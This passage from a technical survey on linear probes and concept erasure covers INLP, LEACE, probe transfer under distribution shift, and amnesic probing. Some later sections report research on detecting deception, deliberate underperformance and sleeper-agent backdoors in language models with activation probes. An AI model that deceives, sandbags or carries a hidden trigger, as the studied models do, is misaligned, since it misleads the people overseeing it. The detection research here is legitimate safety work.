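| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Mean projection | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |

The second round of INLP deletes the rest of the representation. Mean projection and LEACE keep x₂, which carries no information about the label.

INLP can need many rounds because w and δ may be nearly perpendicular. One round lowers the squared distance between the class means by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between w and δ. The study of instruction hierarchies described earlier found an average absolute cosine of 0.02 between the discriminant direction and the difference of means. At that cosine, one round would remove only 0.04% of the squared distance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues add that in support vector machines, the classifiers in many INLP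 experiments, w depends mainly on the points near the boundary between the classes, so it may not reflect where most of the points lie.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier to 50.6% on the word vectors from the INLP study. INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues' comparison with hand-picked directions therefore shows that those directions were poorly chosen, not that capturing gender requires many directions.

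The later rounds of INLP may have little to do with gender. Over 35 rounds, the correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to chance. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised it almost as much, to an average of 0.478.

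Other comparisons gave similar results. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still beat guessing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. In five models, removing one direction optimised to make linear classifiers fail lowered the AUC from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51. After 32 rounds of INLP, it was still 0.58–0.75.

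A stricter goal may require more directions. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to hide gender within each of 28 professions, so they trained each round's classifier on a single profession. Equalising 28 pairs of means can take up to 28 directions, which is still far fewer than 300. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got broadly comparable results on the biographies with one mean projection per profession. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show why hiding a label over the whole population is not enough for this goal. They prove that if two yes/no labels are associated, an edit can hide the first from linear probes both overall and within each class of the second only if it also removes all linear signal about the second.

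### Five quantities called dimension

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, argue that the word "dimension" covers several quantities that need not agree. (They are a different group from the Jin et al. who studied discriminant vectors in 2001.) Their main example has two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is "yes" when S is positive, and the representation is

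x = (S + aN, N).

Changing a shears the plane, moving each point sideways in proportion to its height. This loses no information, because subtracting a times the second activation from the first recovers S. The table lists the five quantities for this example and for the earlier one, where the label is the sign of x₁x₂.

| Quantity | Shear, a = 0 | Shear, a ≠ 0 | Sign of x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension: hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 | 2 |
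| Sufficient linear dimension | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of the covariance between representation and label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear guarding rank: fewest dimensions an edit must remove to defeat linear probes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure count: rounds before INLP stops | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last column, a cross-entropy probe finds nothing to remove, although the label needs two directions. In the shear example, only the erasure count changes with *a*.

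### How a shear changes the count from one to two

We code the label as +1 or −1 and fit it by least squares. N is unrelated to the label, so the best linear prediction is a multiple of S. In terms of the activations, S = x₁ − a x₂, so the first probe's direction is (1, −a).

INLP removes this direction. What remains is the projection onto the perpendicular unit vector (a, 1)/√(1 + a²), which is

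[aS + (1 + a²)N] / √(1 + a²).

Its covariance with the label is

√(2/π) · a / √(1 + a²).

If a = 0, the covariance is zero and the search stops after one round. For any other a, the second probe can predict the label from the remaining direction. Removing that direction leaves no others in the plane, so the count is two.

However, removing one direction is enough to eliminate the label information for every a. The class means differ only in the first activation, so mean projection removes (1, 0) and leaves N, which is independent of the label. The second INLP direction also adds no label information, because the first already gives S, which determines the label exactly.

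The leftover signal can be small. After the first removal, the best linear prediction explains a share

R² = (2/π) · a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²)

of the label's variance, compared with 2/π, or 64%, beforehand. The leftover is largest at a = 1, where it is 13% and a probe would be right 65% of the time. At a = 0.25 it is only 3%. A penalty λ on the squared weights replaces 1 + a² in the formula with 1 + a² + λ, so with a = 1 and λ = 10, only 0.4% is left. Jin and colleagues prove that the count is still two for any finite penalty, provided that the search continues until the probe's weights are exactly zero. A search that stops when accuracy on test data is near chance might stop after one round.

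They prove a similar result for probes with several outputs, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. If S and N each have r components and every round removes all r of the probe's directions, the shear raises the number of removed dimensions from r to 2r, but the sufficient linear dimension and the guarding rank remain r.

### The experiments

In one simulation, Jin and colleagues used eight activations and a target that depended on two hidden variables. They mixed the activations with random linear maps, then removed one direction at a time until the rest had no covariance with the target. When the maps did no stretching, they removed two directions. They then tried maps that stretch some directions more than others, with 50 maps at each of four condition numbers (the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest) from 3 to 1,000. Every one of these maps required removing all eight directions.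 Even the mildest stretching they tried therefore made the number of directions removed depend on the number of activations and not on the target. The stopping rule was extremely strict, though, because they kept removing directions as long as any covariance exceeded numerical error.

A second simulation used the published training and stopping rules of Joseph and colleagues. The target was an angle, S held its sine and cosine, and the representation was again (S + aN, N), now with four activations. The search continued as long as the probe's R² on test data was at least 0.1 and its average error was at most 80°. With 4,000 examples, all 20 runs stopped after one round for a = 0 and a = 0.25, while all 20 continued to at least a second round for each of the five larger values of a, from 0.5 to 2.

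The formula for the leftover signal predicts this pattern. For this target the formula has no factor of 2/π, so R² after the first round should be 0.05 at a = 0.25, which is below the threshold, and 0.20 at a = 1, where Jin and colleagues measured 0.195.

At a = 1, the runs lasted 5.75 rounds on average, even with a limit of eight. Joseph and colleagues count two dimensions per round, which would give 11.5 dimensions in a space that has four. The count can exceed four because the published procedure does not force each probe's weights to be perpendicular to the directions already removed, so part of what a later probe removes may already be gone.

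The count also depends on the amount of data. With 500 examples and no shear, 9 of the 20 runs went past the first round. In another simulation with 1,024 activations, the label was the sign of a single activation. Removing that activation left an AUC of 0.50. Removing the mean-difference direction instead left an AUC of 0.88 when the direction was estimated from 100 examples and 0.57 when it was estimated from 8,000. Signal left after one removal is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a second direction. Joseph and colleagues, whose steering test is described below, fitted their probes on only 240 videos with 1,024 activations.

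The last experiment used frozen features from V-JEPA 2, one of the video models that Joseph and colleagues studied. The label was whether a hand in an image was touching an object. Jin and colleagues stretched the 1,024 activations, standardised each one, removed ten directions, undid the stretching, and then tested a probe. Its AUC was 0.60 without stretching, 0.67 when the stretch had a condition number of 2, and 0.79 when it had a condition number of 10, so the same ten rounds removed much less of the signal in the stretched coordinates.

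Repeating the test with a new probe tuned for each map gave the same pattern. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in the original coordinates and to 0.78 in the stretched ones, and was higher with stretching in all 25 comparisons. Twenty random rotations made no difference, as expected, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. The maps were chosen by hand, so the experiment shows only that coordinates can matter in real features. It does not estimate how many directions "touching" needs.

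### When the count is stable

INLP relies on ordinary lengths and angles, which a shear or a stretch changes. Jin and colleagues prove that the count is stable if the rule for measuring lengths and angles changes along with the coordinates. Let a positive-definite matrix G, the metric, define that rule for weight vectors. Removing w then means replacing x with

x − (w·x / wᵀGw) Gw,

which is INLP when G is the identity. Now change the coordinates to z = Mx, with M invertible. To give the same scores, the probe needs the weights M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M transposed. If MGMᵀ replaces G, then wᵀGw keeps its value and Gw becomes MGw. The edited z is therefore M times the edited x. The next probe faces the same problem in different coordinates, so every later round matches too, and so does the count.

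Any penalty on the probe's weights must also be converted to the new coordinates, because stretching the coordinates changes which solutions an ordinary penalty on squared weights favours.

The covariance matrix Σ is a natural choice of metric because it updates automatically when a linear map M is applied to the activations x, becoming MΣMᵀ. With this metric, the successive directions are covariance-orthogonal. In the simulation with eight activations, using it gave a count of two for every map. On the video features, it gave an AUC of 0.52 after ten rounds, regardless of how much the activations had been stretched.

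For a yes/no label, this stability means that the count cannot measure how distributed the concept is. If G = Σ and w is the discriminant direction, then Gw = δ, and the edit is the same as LEACE except for centring. With unlimited data and an unpenalised least-squares probe, the search therefore stops after one round for any yes/no label whose class means differ. The count is one whether the concept comes from a single hidden variable or from hundreds.

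Any positive-definite metric gives a stable count if it is converted properly, so Jin and colleagues do not claim that covariance is the correct one. In practice, there may be too few examples to invert the estimated covariance, and the usual remedy of shrinking it towards the identity matrix makes the result depend on the coordinates again.

### Are the network's own coordinates special?

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) argues against giving the coordinates in which a network computes priority over stretched ones. If the next step is linear, an invertible change to a layer's coordinates leaves the network's output unchanged as long as the next weights are adjusted to match. Lengths and angles are then a matter of convention.

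But real networks contain nonlinear steps. Some act on each activation separately, and others divide a vector by its length, so a stretched layer would need a different network after it. Training also usually penalises large weights in the original coordinates. These are good reasons to study a network in its original coordinates, particularly when the aim is to change its activations.

Joseph and colleagues counted directions and also used probes from one set of videos to edit the activations for another set, so that the ball would appear to move at a chosen angle. A separate probe then read the angle from the edited activations. Its reading differed from the chosen angle by 83° on average before editing, and still by more than 50° after editing along the directions of one to five probes. With 20 probes, the average difference was 12°.

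Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about a particular subspace in the network's own coordinates. They also accept the study's findings on where direction becomes readable and how individual units respond to it, and they do not dispute that INLP can remove linear information. They object only to treating the count as a dimension that does not depend on coordinates. They did not rerun the procedure on the original study's activations or repeat its steering experiment.

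The steering result is still not strong evidence that direction occupies dozens of dimensions. The separate probe had two outputs, so it depended on only two directions, and an edit along those two could have made it output any angle. A more likely reason for needing 20 probes is that probe weights are poor directions to edit along, as the logistic-regression direction was in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment.

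Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, show that INLP subspaces can be useful for control. They strengthened or weakened a persona, such as a habit of using emoji, by scaling the part of a language model's activations in such a subspace. In Llama-3-8B, this raised emoji use by 71% or lowered it by 54%, compared with 30% and 17% for adding or subtracting the difference of means. However, subtracting the difference of means reduced refusals by 22%, compared with 4% for their method. They attribute their method's advantage to scaling the existing component instead of adding a fixed amount, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more directions.

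They also suggest that Llama responds more gradually than a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, because its persona subspaces have fewer dimensions. The count is least reliable for comparing models, because each model has its own coordinates and pattern of stretching. The same problem affects comparisons between layers, so the rise from 40–50 directions to 80 in the video models may partly reflect activations that are more stretched near the output.

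Always using the network's own coordinates would determine which count to report, but that count still might not equal the number of dimensions the label needs. For example, if a network's two activations were S + N and N, INLP would find two directions, although the label needs only one. Even in fixed coordinates, the count can vary with the details of the procedure. For layer 8 of the same video model, Joseph and colleagues list 136 dimensions for direction of motion in one appendix table, but in their steering experiment they ran out of useful probes after 25, which makes 50 dimensions at two per probe.

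## What extra directions buy when the data change

A direction that adds no label information in the training data can add a lot in new data. The best direction for a probe depends on how the activations vary together and on which other features accompany the label, and both can change. If an experimenter keeps several directions, the subspace they span may contain the new best direction, and a few new labelled examples may be enough to find it. Whether it does depends on the kind of change, and labels from the old data are not a reliable way to tell.

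### How the best direction moves

Suppose the class means in the two-coordinate example stay the same, but the covariance between the activations changes from 0.6 to −0.6. The discriminant direction then changes from (1, −0.6) to (1, 0.6). The old direction subtracts 0.6x₂ from x₁, which cancelled noise in the original data but adds noise in the new data. Along the old direction, the separation between the classes falls from 2.5 to 1.39 standard deviations, accuracy from 89% to 76%, and label information from 0.64 to 0.28 bits.

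Greedy orthogonal selection would have kept (0.6, 1) as its second direction. That direction added nothing to the first in the old data, but it adds 0.36 bits in the new data because the two directions span the plane, which still holds 0.64 bits. The experimenter has to refit the readout on new examples to use those bits.

A misleading correlation can move the best direction too. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In 95% of its 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, so a probe trained on them adds evidence from the background to evidence from the bird. In images that break this pattern, the background indicates the wrong bird, so the best probe for them subtracts the background evidence. If the two kinds of evidence lie along perpendicular directions and have equal weight, the old and new probes are at right angles.

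### The generalisation bound

Chen and colleagues bound the loss of the classifier that Project and Probe fits to k greedy directions with M new labelled examples. Let w_T be the best linear classifier on the new data, and P the orthogonal projection onto the kept directions. Up to constant factors, the fitted classifier's loss exceeds that of w_T by at most

‖w_T − Pw_T‖ + (√k + B √ln(1/η)) / √M,

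where B is the largest possible loss and η is the chance that the bound fails.

The term ‖w_T − Pw_T‖ is the length of the part of w_T outside the subspace. Replacing w_T with Pw_T changes each input x's score by (w_T − Pw_T)·x, and a loss with bounded slope changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. In the two-coordinate example, with w_T scaled to length 1, the length outside the subspace is 0.88 with one direction and zero with two.

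The other term is the error from fitting k weights to M examples. It grows as √(k/M), so doubling the number of directions requires twice as many new examples to keep it the same, however the data have changed. A larger k can therefore lower or raise the total.

The proof of the √(k/M) rate contains a slip. Chen and colleagues assume that each activation has bounded size and infer that the projected vector's length is at most of order √k. But if all D activations equal 1, projecting them onto the unit vector with equal entries gives a length of √D, even though k = 1. The rate still holds if the projected numbers are bounded, which is a reasonable assumption for a small set of directions.

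More seriously, the bound does not explain why the greedy directions should contain w_T. The part of w_T outside a random k-dimensional subspace has about √(1 − k/D) of its length, or 97% for 64 directions out of 1,024. If the data have not changed, the first greedy direction already captures all of w_T. For changed data, Chen and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes whose means stay fixed while their shared covariance changes. Their result for greedy selection uses only the first direction, and the rate that improves with k applies to random subspaces, so they do not prove that the second greedy direction is better than a random one.

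The Foley–Sammon recursion gives some idea of when it would be. With unlimited data from the shared-covariance Gaussian model, the first k greedy directions span

Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ.

Suppose the new data contain a little extra noise, with variance τ in every direction. The new best direction is (Σ + τI)⁻¹δ, or approximately Σ⁻¹δ − τΣ⁻²δ, and this approximation lies in the span of the first two greedy directions. Other changes in covariance can move the best direction outside that span. If the old covariance was the same in every direction, all the vectors in the list are parallel to δ, so the search has no basis for choosing a second direction.

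### The image experiments of 2023

Chen and colleagues first simulated their Gaussian model with 20 activations. When the data did not change, one direction gave the highest accuracy for every number of new examples. Under the largest change, keeping too few directions lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, and keeping all 20 was best.

They then tested six image datasets, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They used 2 to 128 new examples per label on four datasets and 1 to 5 on the other two. They averaged results over ten runs and compared the method with random directions and with an ordinary probe fitted to all the activations of the new examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the last two datasets. Living17 has 17 categories of animal, with different subgroups in the old and new data. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of building or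 land use, and the new images come from Africa.

| Dataset | New examples per class | Random directions | Ordinary probe | Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 1 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| Living17 | 2 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Living17 | 5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FMoW | 1 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| FMoW | 2 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FMoW | 5 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

The gains over the ordinary probe range from 0.4 to 4.7 points. The 5–15% gains in the paper's abstract are for the other four datasets. On Living17, the advantage almost disappears at five examples per class, where random directions do equally well.

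The best number of directions depended on how much the data had changed. One direction was best on images that followed the old pattern, both in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. On images that broke the pattern, more directions helped, provided there were enough new examples to fit them. More directions also helped on collages of four small pictures, all of which predicted the label in the old data but only one of which did in each new dataset.

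Chen and colleagues also checked which classifiers the Waterbirds directions could reproduce. The earliest directions were closer to a classifier fitted to images that followed the pattern than to one fitted to images that broke it, but a small number of directions captured both, while a random basis needed many more. They describe the second classifier as focusing on the bird itself. It may also use the background, because in images that break the pattern each background predicts the opposite of its usual label.

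Without the requirement that directions be perpendicular, the method still coped with mild changes in the data but often failed on severe ones, because it tended to learn only the misleading feature. An unconstrained search returns roughly the same direction k times, so this test shows that several different directions are better than one, but it doesn't compare perpendicular directions with alternatives such as uncorrelated ones.

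The tuning also favoured the method. Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate, the weight penalty and k using labelled validation data from the new distribution, which someone with only two labelled images per class would not have. They acknowledge that tuning without such data is an open problem. They tried values of k from 1 to 1,024, and at 1,024 the projection keeps the whole representation, so the options included an almost ordinary probe.

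### When the old data hide the new direction

Xue, Payani and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, give an example in which Project and Probe discards the direction it will need. In the old data, each input shows its label along either v₁ or v₂, and v₃ contains only noise. In the new data, each input shows its label along either v₂ or v₃, and v₁ contains only noise. A search on the old data has no reason to keep v₃, so a classifier on the projected numbers can do nothing with half of the new inputs. With labels of ±1, its mean squared error is at least about 0.5 however many new examples it gets. (A projection that kept all three directions would lose nothing, but would also save nothing.)

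Their own method, MixPro, does not use the projection. It takes a fixed weighted average of each old representation and a randomly chosen new one of the same class, then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the averages. In the example above, its error goes to zero as the noise shrinks and the number of new examples grows. Across eight image datasets, MixPro beat the other methods by an average of 4.3% with two new examples per class and 3.9% with four.

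In those experiments, Project and Probe did better when the new data contained all subgroups equally than when they contained only images that broke the old pattern. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that Project and Probe was best or joint best on every dataset. The two teams used different networks, and each was testing its own method against others, so neither result is conclusive. Xue and colleagues also repeated five of the comparisons using cross-validation on the few new examples, a more realistic way to tune the methods. Accuracy mostly fell by less than 10%, and MixPro remained the best method.

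### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

An old probe works on new data if its scores there agree with those of a probe trained on the new data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, measure this agreement by

uᵀΩv / √(uᵀΩu · vᵀΩv),

where u is the old probe's direction, v is the new probe's, and Ω is the covariance of all the new data, with both classes together. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Ordinary cosine similarity replaces Ω with the identity matrix, so it gives equal weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. In the two-coordinate example with the changed covariance, the old and new probes have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.47 and a Mahalanobis one of 0.73.

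For balanced classes, the similarity depends on only two numbers: s, the separation of the new classes along u, and Δ, the largest separation along any direction. The derivation starts from Ω = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where Σ is the covariance within classes, and takes v to be the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ. If u has unit variance within classes, so that u·δ = s, then

- uᵀΩv = s(1 + Δ²/4),
- uᵀΩu = 1 + s²/4,
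- vᵀΩv = Δ²(1 + Δ²/4).

Substituting these into the definition gives

(s/Δ) √[(1 + Δ²/4) / (1 + s²/4)],

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as Δ grows. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the old probe's AUC on the new data is Φ(s/√2). Both quantities are S-shaped functions of s, and they level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. Similarities of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83 correspond to AUCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Near a similarity of zero, the slope is 1/√π, or 0.56.

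Ying and colleagues tested this with three language models on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. In each of eight combinations of model, layer and subject, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 93% of the variance in AUC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained between 6% and 72%. This weakens an argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that probes fail to transfer because the cosine similarity between probes for different tasks is low. In that paper's data, cosine similarity had a correlation of only 0.59 with performance on the other task.

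The close fit is less surprising because a very large Δ makes the new probe's scores practically the same as the labels. The similarity then becomes the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels, which is nearly what AUC measures. The estimated Δ was above 20 on every language dataset, but some of that is probably overfitting, since one dataset had only 371 examples and the largest model has 8,192 activations per layer. An overfitted probe also reproduces the labels of its training data, which has the same effect on the similarity.

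The method also needs labelled new data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUC directly. Its main use is to explain why probes at large angles to each other can still agree. It predicts AUC, not accuracy, so a probe with a high predicted AUC can still make many mistakes if its cut-off is wrong for the new data. The fit also gets worse when the conditions of the derivation don't hold. The share of variance explained fell from 98% to 79% when the new probe was a difference of means, and to 83% when Ying and colleagues used the within-class covariance instead of Ω. In simulations, it was 84% with unbalanced classes and 67% with poorly separated ones.

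### Language models

Probes on language models often do much worse on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests small neural-network probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and an average of 0.27 on new data. Probes on the last layer fell from 0.52 to 0.06. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance, apparently because they relied on the language and topic of the text.

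A misleading correlation can reverse a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a test of whether lie detectors respond to compliance instead of truth. Nearly all the probes from earlier work fell below chance on it, although most had AUCs of 0.86–0.94 on another test.

More varied training data can fix some of these failures without any extra directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, such as logical claims and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on one kind worked on the other four, but its AUC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt had asked for dishonesty, so that a true statement counted as a lie. One linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. A single direction therefore covered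 all the cases, but the narrower training data had not been enough to find it.

They then used iterative nullspace projection to extract five perpendicular directions from the combined data, each accurate on all the datasets. As with other counts of perpendicular directions, this does not show that the model has five separate representations of truth. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that were accurate on one dataset but near chance on the others. A search restricted to that one dataset could easily choose such a direction.

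Probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones, so in 2024 Bürger and colleagues added a second direction, proposing a two-dimensional subspace from which a linear probe can read truth in both. But according to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the direction for affirmative statements and the one for all statements become more alike in more capable models, so the second direction should matter less. In that paper's tests, the two-direction probe behaved much like a difference-of-means probe. Two directions may not be enough for other changes in the data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth probes transfer much less well when judging a statement takes even a few extra steps of computation.

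Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether a small subspace can help probes generalize. They trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then applied them to other kinds of deception. An ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the new data reached 0.94 and 0.87 using only the 100 directions of greatest variance in the role-playing data, so those directions did contain the label information.

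Yoo and Skapars then added these directions one at a time. At each step they chose the direction that most improved performance on the new data, but they always fitted the probe's weights to the old data. With about 15 directions, the AUC rose to 0.93 for insider trading and 0.83 for underperformance. Choosing the same number of directions by variance did much worse. Choosing the directions that the old probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the whole representation. Only two of that probe's 15 most heavily weighted directions appear in any of the selections that transferred.

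This result casts some doubt on Project and Probe, which also prefers directions that predict the old labels, but it is not a direct test because Project and Probe refits its weights on new examples. The selection also used labels from the new data, so the result shows that a good subspace exists but not how to find it beforehand. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction from examples and rate how likely it was to reveal deception elsewhere. The 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.88 for insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 for underperformance. All the results come from one model and 231 training examples.

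Directions that are easier to interpret do not always transfer better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. These probes often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations across eight datasets with altered prompts, such as prompts in another language.

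The network can also change while the data stay the same. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested whether they could detect answers that had been changed to please the user. The AUC was 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in its chat version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports better results for probes that detect harmful requests. He trained them on four base models and reused them unchanged on two successors of each, one trained for reasoning and one for chat. On one set of prompts, their AUC was 0.15–0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. On another set, the advantage was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

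## What a successful probe shows about how the network works

A probe that predicts a label accurately on new data shows that a projection of the representation carries information about that label. Researchers often want to conclude that the network also represents the label along the probe's direction and uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues separate two claims: that by the chosen layer the network has turned the input into activations from which a linear readout can recover the label (formation), and that later layers depend on that part of the activations (use). A probe tests only formation, and even there it can mislead, because it may be detecting a different property that correlates with the label.

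### Reading a correlated property

A probe learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, which may not be the property the experimenter had in mind. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* when they traced what feeds into a probe for "reasoning" in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The positive examples came from a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, and the negative examples were trivia questions that need only one.

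Researchers traced the probe by replacing the network's feed-forward blocks, the main nonlinear part of each layer, with a cross-layer transcoder. This second network learns to reproduce the blocks' output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Because the output is now a sum, they could estimate how much each feature contributes to the probe's score v·x on a given prompt. One feature, which responds to a choice between two options, as in "formal or casual", contributed in 71 reasoning prompts and no trivia prompts.

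If there were 100 prompts of each kind, labeling a prompt "reasoning" whenever this feature contributes would be right 85.5% of the time. The probe was right 87.6% of the time. The feature alone would carry 0.50 bits about the label, while the probe's accuracy implies only that the probe carries at least 0.46 bits. The probe's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that it detects anything about reasoning beyond the form of the question.

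The other probes had similar problems. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responded to place names and counted as a sign of falsehood. For sentiment, the most informative feature contributed in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to respond to the type of text rather than its sentiment.

The toxicity data paired each toxic sentence with a polite rewrite on the same topic. Palit and colleagues argue that this isolates the intent to harm, but two first-layer features that respond to slurs and swear words accounted for much of the probe's score. The pairing stopped the probe from using topic as a shortcut, but the rewrites changed the wording, so the probe could still use that.

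Control tasks do not detect this kind of error, because their random labels are unrelated to both the intended property and the correlated one. Detecting it requires examples that have one property without the other, such as comparison questions that need only one fact and multi-step questions that involve no comparison. The test of lie detectors in the previous section did this by separating truth from compliance.

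### Readable but unused

Even when a probe reads exactly the intended property, the network may not use that property. Earlier layers' results stay in the residual stream, so information can remain there long after its last use. As noted earlier, a probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property such as part of speech when it predicts words. They erased the property from BERT's representations with iterative nullspace projection, passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much erasing it changed the predictions.

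Neither outcome of this test is easy to interpret. If the predictions do not change, the network may still use the property. Barez and colleagues point out that it may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route. The erasure may also be incomplete, since a nonlinear readout can often still recover the property. If the predictions do change, the removal may have destroyed something else, because iterative nullspace projection tends to remove far more dimensions than necessary. An experimenter can check for this damage by removing the same number of random directions, and can reduce it with a smaller edit such as LEACE.

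Palit and colleagues worked with individual features instead of directions. For each prompt, they traced which features fed only the probe's score, only the network's most likely next token, or both. They then removed each of these three groups in turn, on 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell in the last three columns shows the probe's score after the removal, then the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

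| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

Removing the probe-only features for toxicity cut the score by 60% without changing any tokens. Removing the token-only features changed every token but barely changed the score. Truthfulness was a partial exception, since removing its probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens.

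In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the token-only features changed the token on every prompt for all four concepts, and removing the probe-only features never changed it. The scores changed less consistently. The toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10, but the sentiment score overshot zero, rising from −0.47 to 2.40. The truthfulness score did not change. Its probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 features of its own, so there was little to remove.

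Palit and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the machinery for representing a concept is separable from the machinery for producing output, because much of the result follows from how they sorted the features. Each graph kept only the features that together explained 80% of the estimated effect on its target, so a feature missing from the token's graph already had little estimated effect on the token. The groups also differed in size, with about 130 probe-only features and 539 token-only ones for reasoning.

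The last column of the table is better evidence of what the network uses. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones did, and it changed 38% of the tokens. Much of what the probe reads therefore comes from features that affect the output. But a token can change for reasons unrelated to toxicity, and removing features could still affect later words when the next token stays the same. The experiment does show that a probe's score can fall a long way with no immediate change in behaviour, so a high score on a prompt is weak evidence that the concept is affecting the next word.

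A gentler test asks how sensitive the network's loss is to small changes within the probe's subspace. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, computed the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, and then the share of its squared length inside the subspace:

Σ‖Ug‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

where the rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. A random subspace with k of the D dimensions would capture k/D on average. They took the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two shares and subtracted the same quantity for a control probe, to leave the part specific to the concept.

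One study followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 checkpoints in the training of two Pythia language models. Probe scores mostly rose and then levelled off, but the model's sensitivity to changes in the probe's directions often followed a different pattern. For part of speech, sensitivity peaked within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, though it stayed above zero, while the probe could still read the property as well as before. For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, sensitivity first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply. The gradient shows that later layers respond to changes in those directions, but not that they respond to the property itself, because other features may share the subspace.

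For some purposes, such as detection, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" and prompts where it answers "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet projecting activations onto this direction identified triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. Triggered and untriggered inputs apparently lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe is therefore a good alarm, at least for this model, but it provides almost no evidence about how the backdoor works.

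### Reading and writing directions

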